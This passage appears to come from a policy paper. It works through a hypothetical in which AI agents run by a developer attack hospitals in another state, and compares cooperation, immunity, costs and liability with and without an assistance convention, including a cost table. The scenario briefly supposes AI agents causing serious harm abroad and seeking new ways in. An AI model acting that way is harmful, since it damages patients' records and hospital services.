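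C's ministry agrees on Sunday evening to send a remote team. Each hospital then has to give the team access separately, and two refuse because the servers hold patients' records. The team finds a flaw in the hospitals' software, and no rule determines whether C's intelligence service may keep it secret. C is worried about lawsuits and tells its staff only to advise, so B's tired technicians do the repairs.

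Now suppose all three states have signed clauses modelled on the Convention. Under the clause based on Article 2, B's contact point sends a request at 03:00, asking C for specialists and A for the agents' records and an immediate stop. C replies within the hour. It has already filed its financial terms, as the Article 2 clause requires, and it offers the first ten days free under the Article 7 clause. B accepted C's roster months ago, so the team has immunity under the Article 8 clause. The clause based on Article 6 protects the patients' records, and the exception described above lets C warn its own hospitals about the flaw.

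Article 3 of the Convention requires B, as the requesting State, to provide local facilities as far as it can, but B can give access to a private hospital's servers only if its own law or a contract allows it. B should have arranged this access with the hospitals before the attack.

Article 2 requires only a prompt decision, so A could refuse at 03:30 and still comply. To be sure of stopping the agents, B would need A to accept a duty to make companies under its control suspend a system that is causing serious harm abroad. The nuclear treaty has no equivalent duty, and the governments that control most of the leading developers would find this the hardest clause to accept. Without it, C's team can isolate and rebuild the hospitals' systems, but the agents may find another way in.

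During the repairs, someone runs a clean-up program that deletes one hospital's appointment records, which cost €200,000 to rebuild. The attack itself has cost the hospitals €5 million. The last column of the table assumes that the developer's engineers did the repairs instead of C's team, at the company's expense, and that the agreement denies them an indemnity.

| Cost | No agreement | Agreement, C's team | Agreement, the developer's engineers |
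|---|---|---|---|
| Eight responders for ten days, €120,000 | B or C, after negotiation | C | Developer |
| Deleted records, €200,000 | Hospital, unless it can recover the money from whoever did the repairs | B | Developer, if the hospital can prove who deleted them |
| Original attack, €5 million | Hospitals, unless they can recover it from the developer | Same | Same |

The agreement lets C's team start work on Saturday morning and settles the two smaller sums. It does not settle the €5 million, because the Convention's rules on claims deal with damage that helpers cause. The hospitals would have to pursue the company themselves, possibly in A's courts, and the logs that C's team copied before the repairs may be their best evidence.
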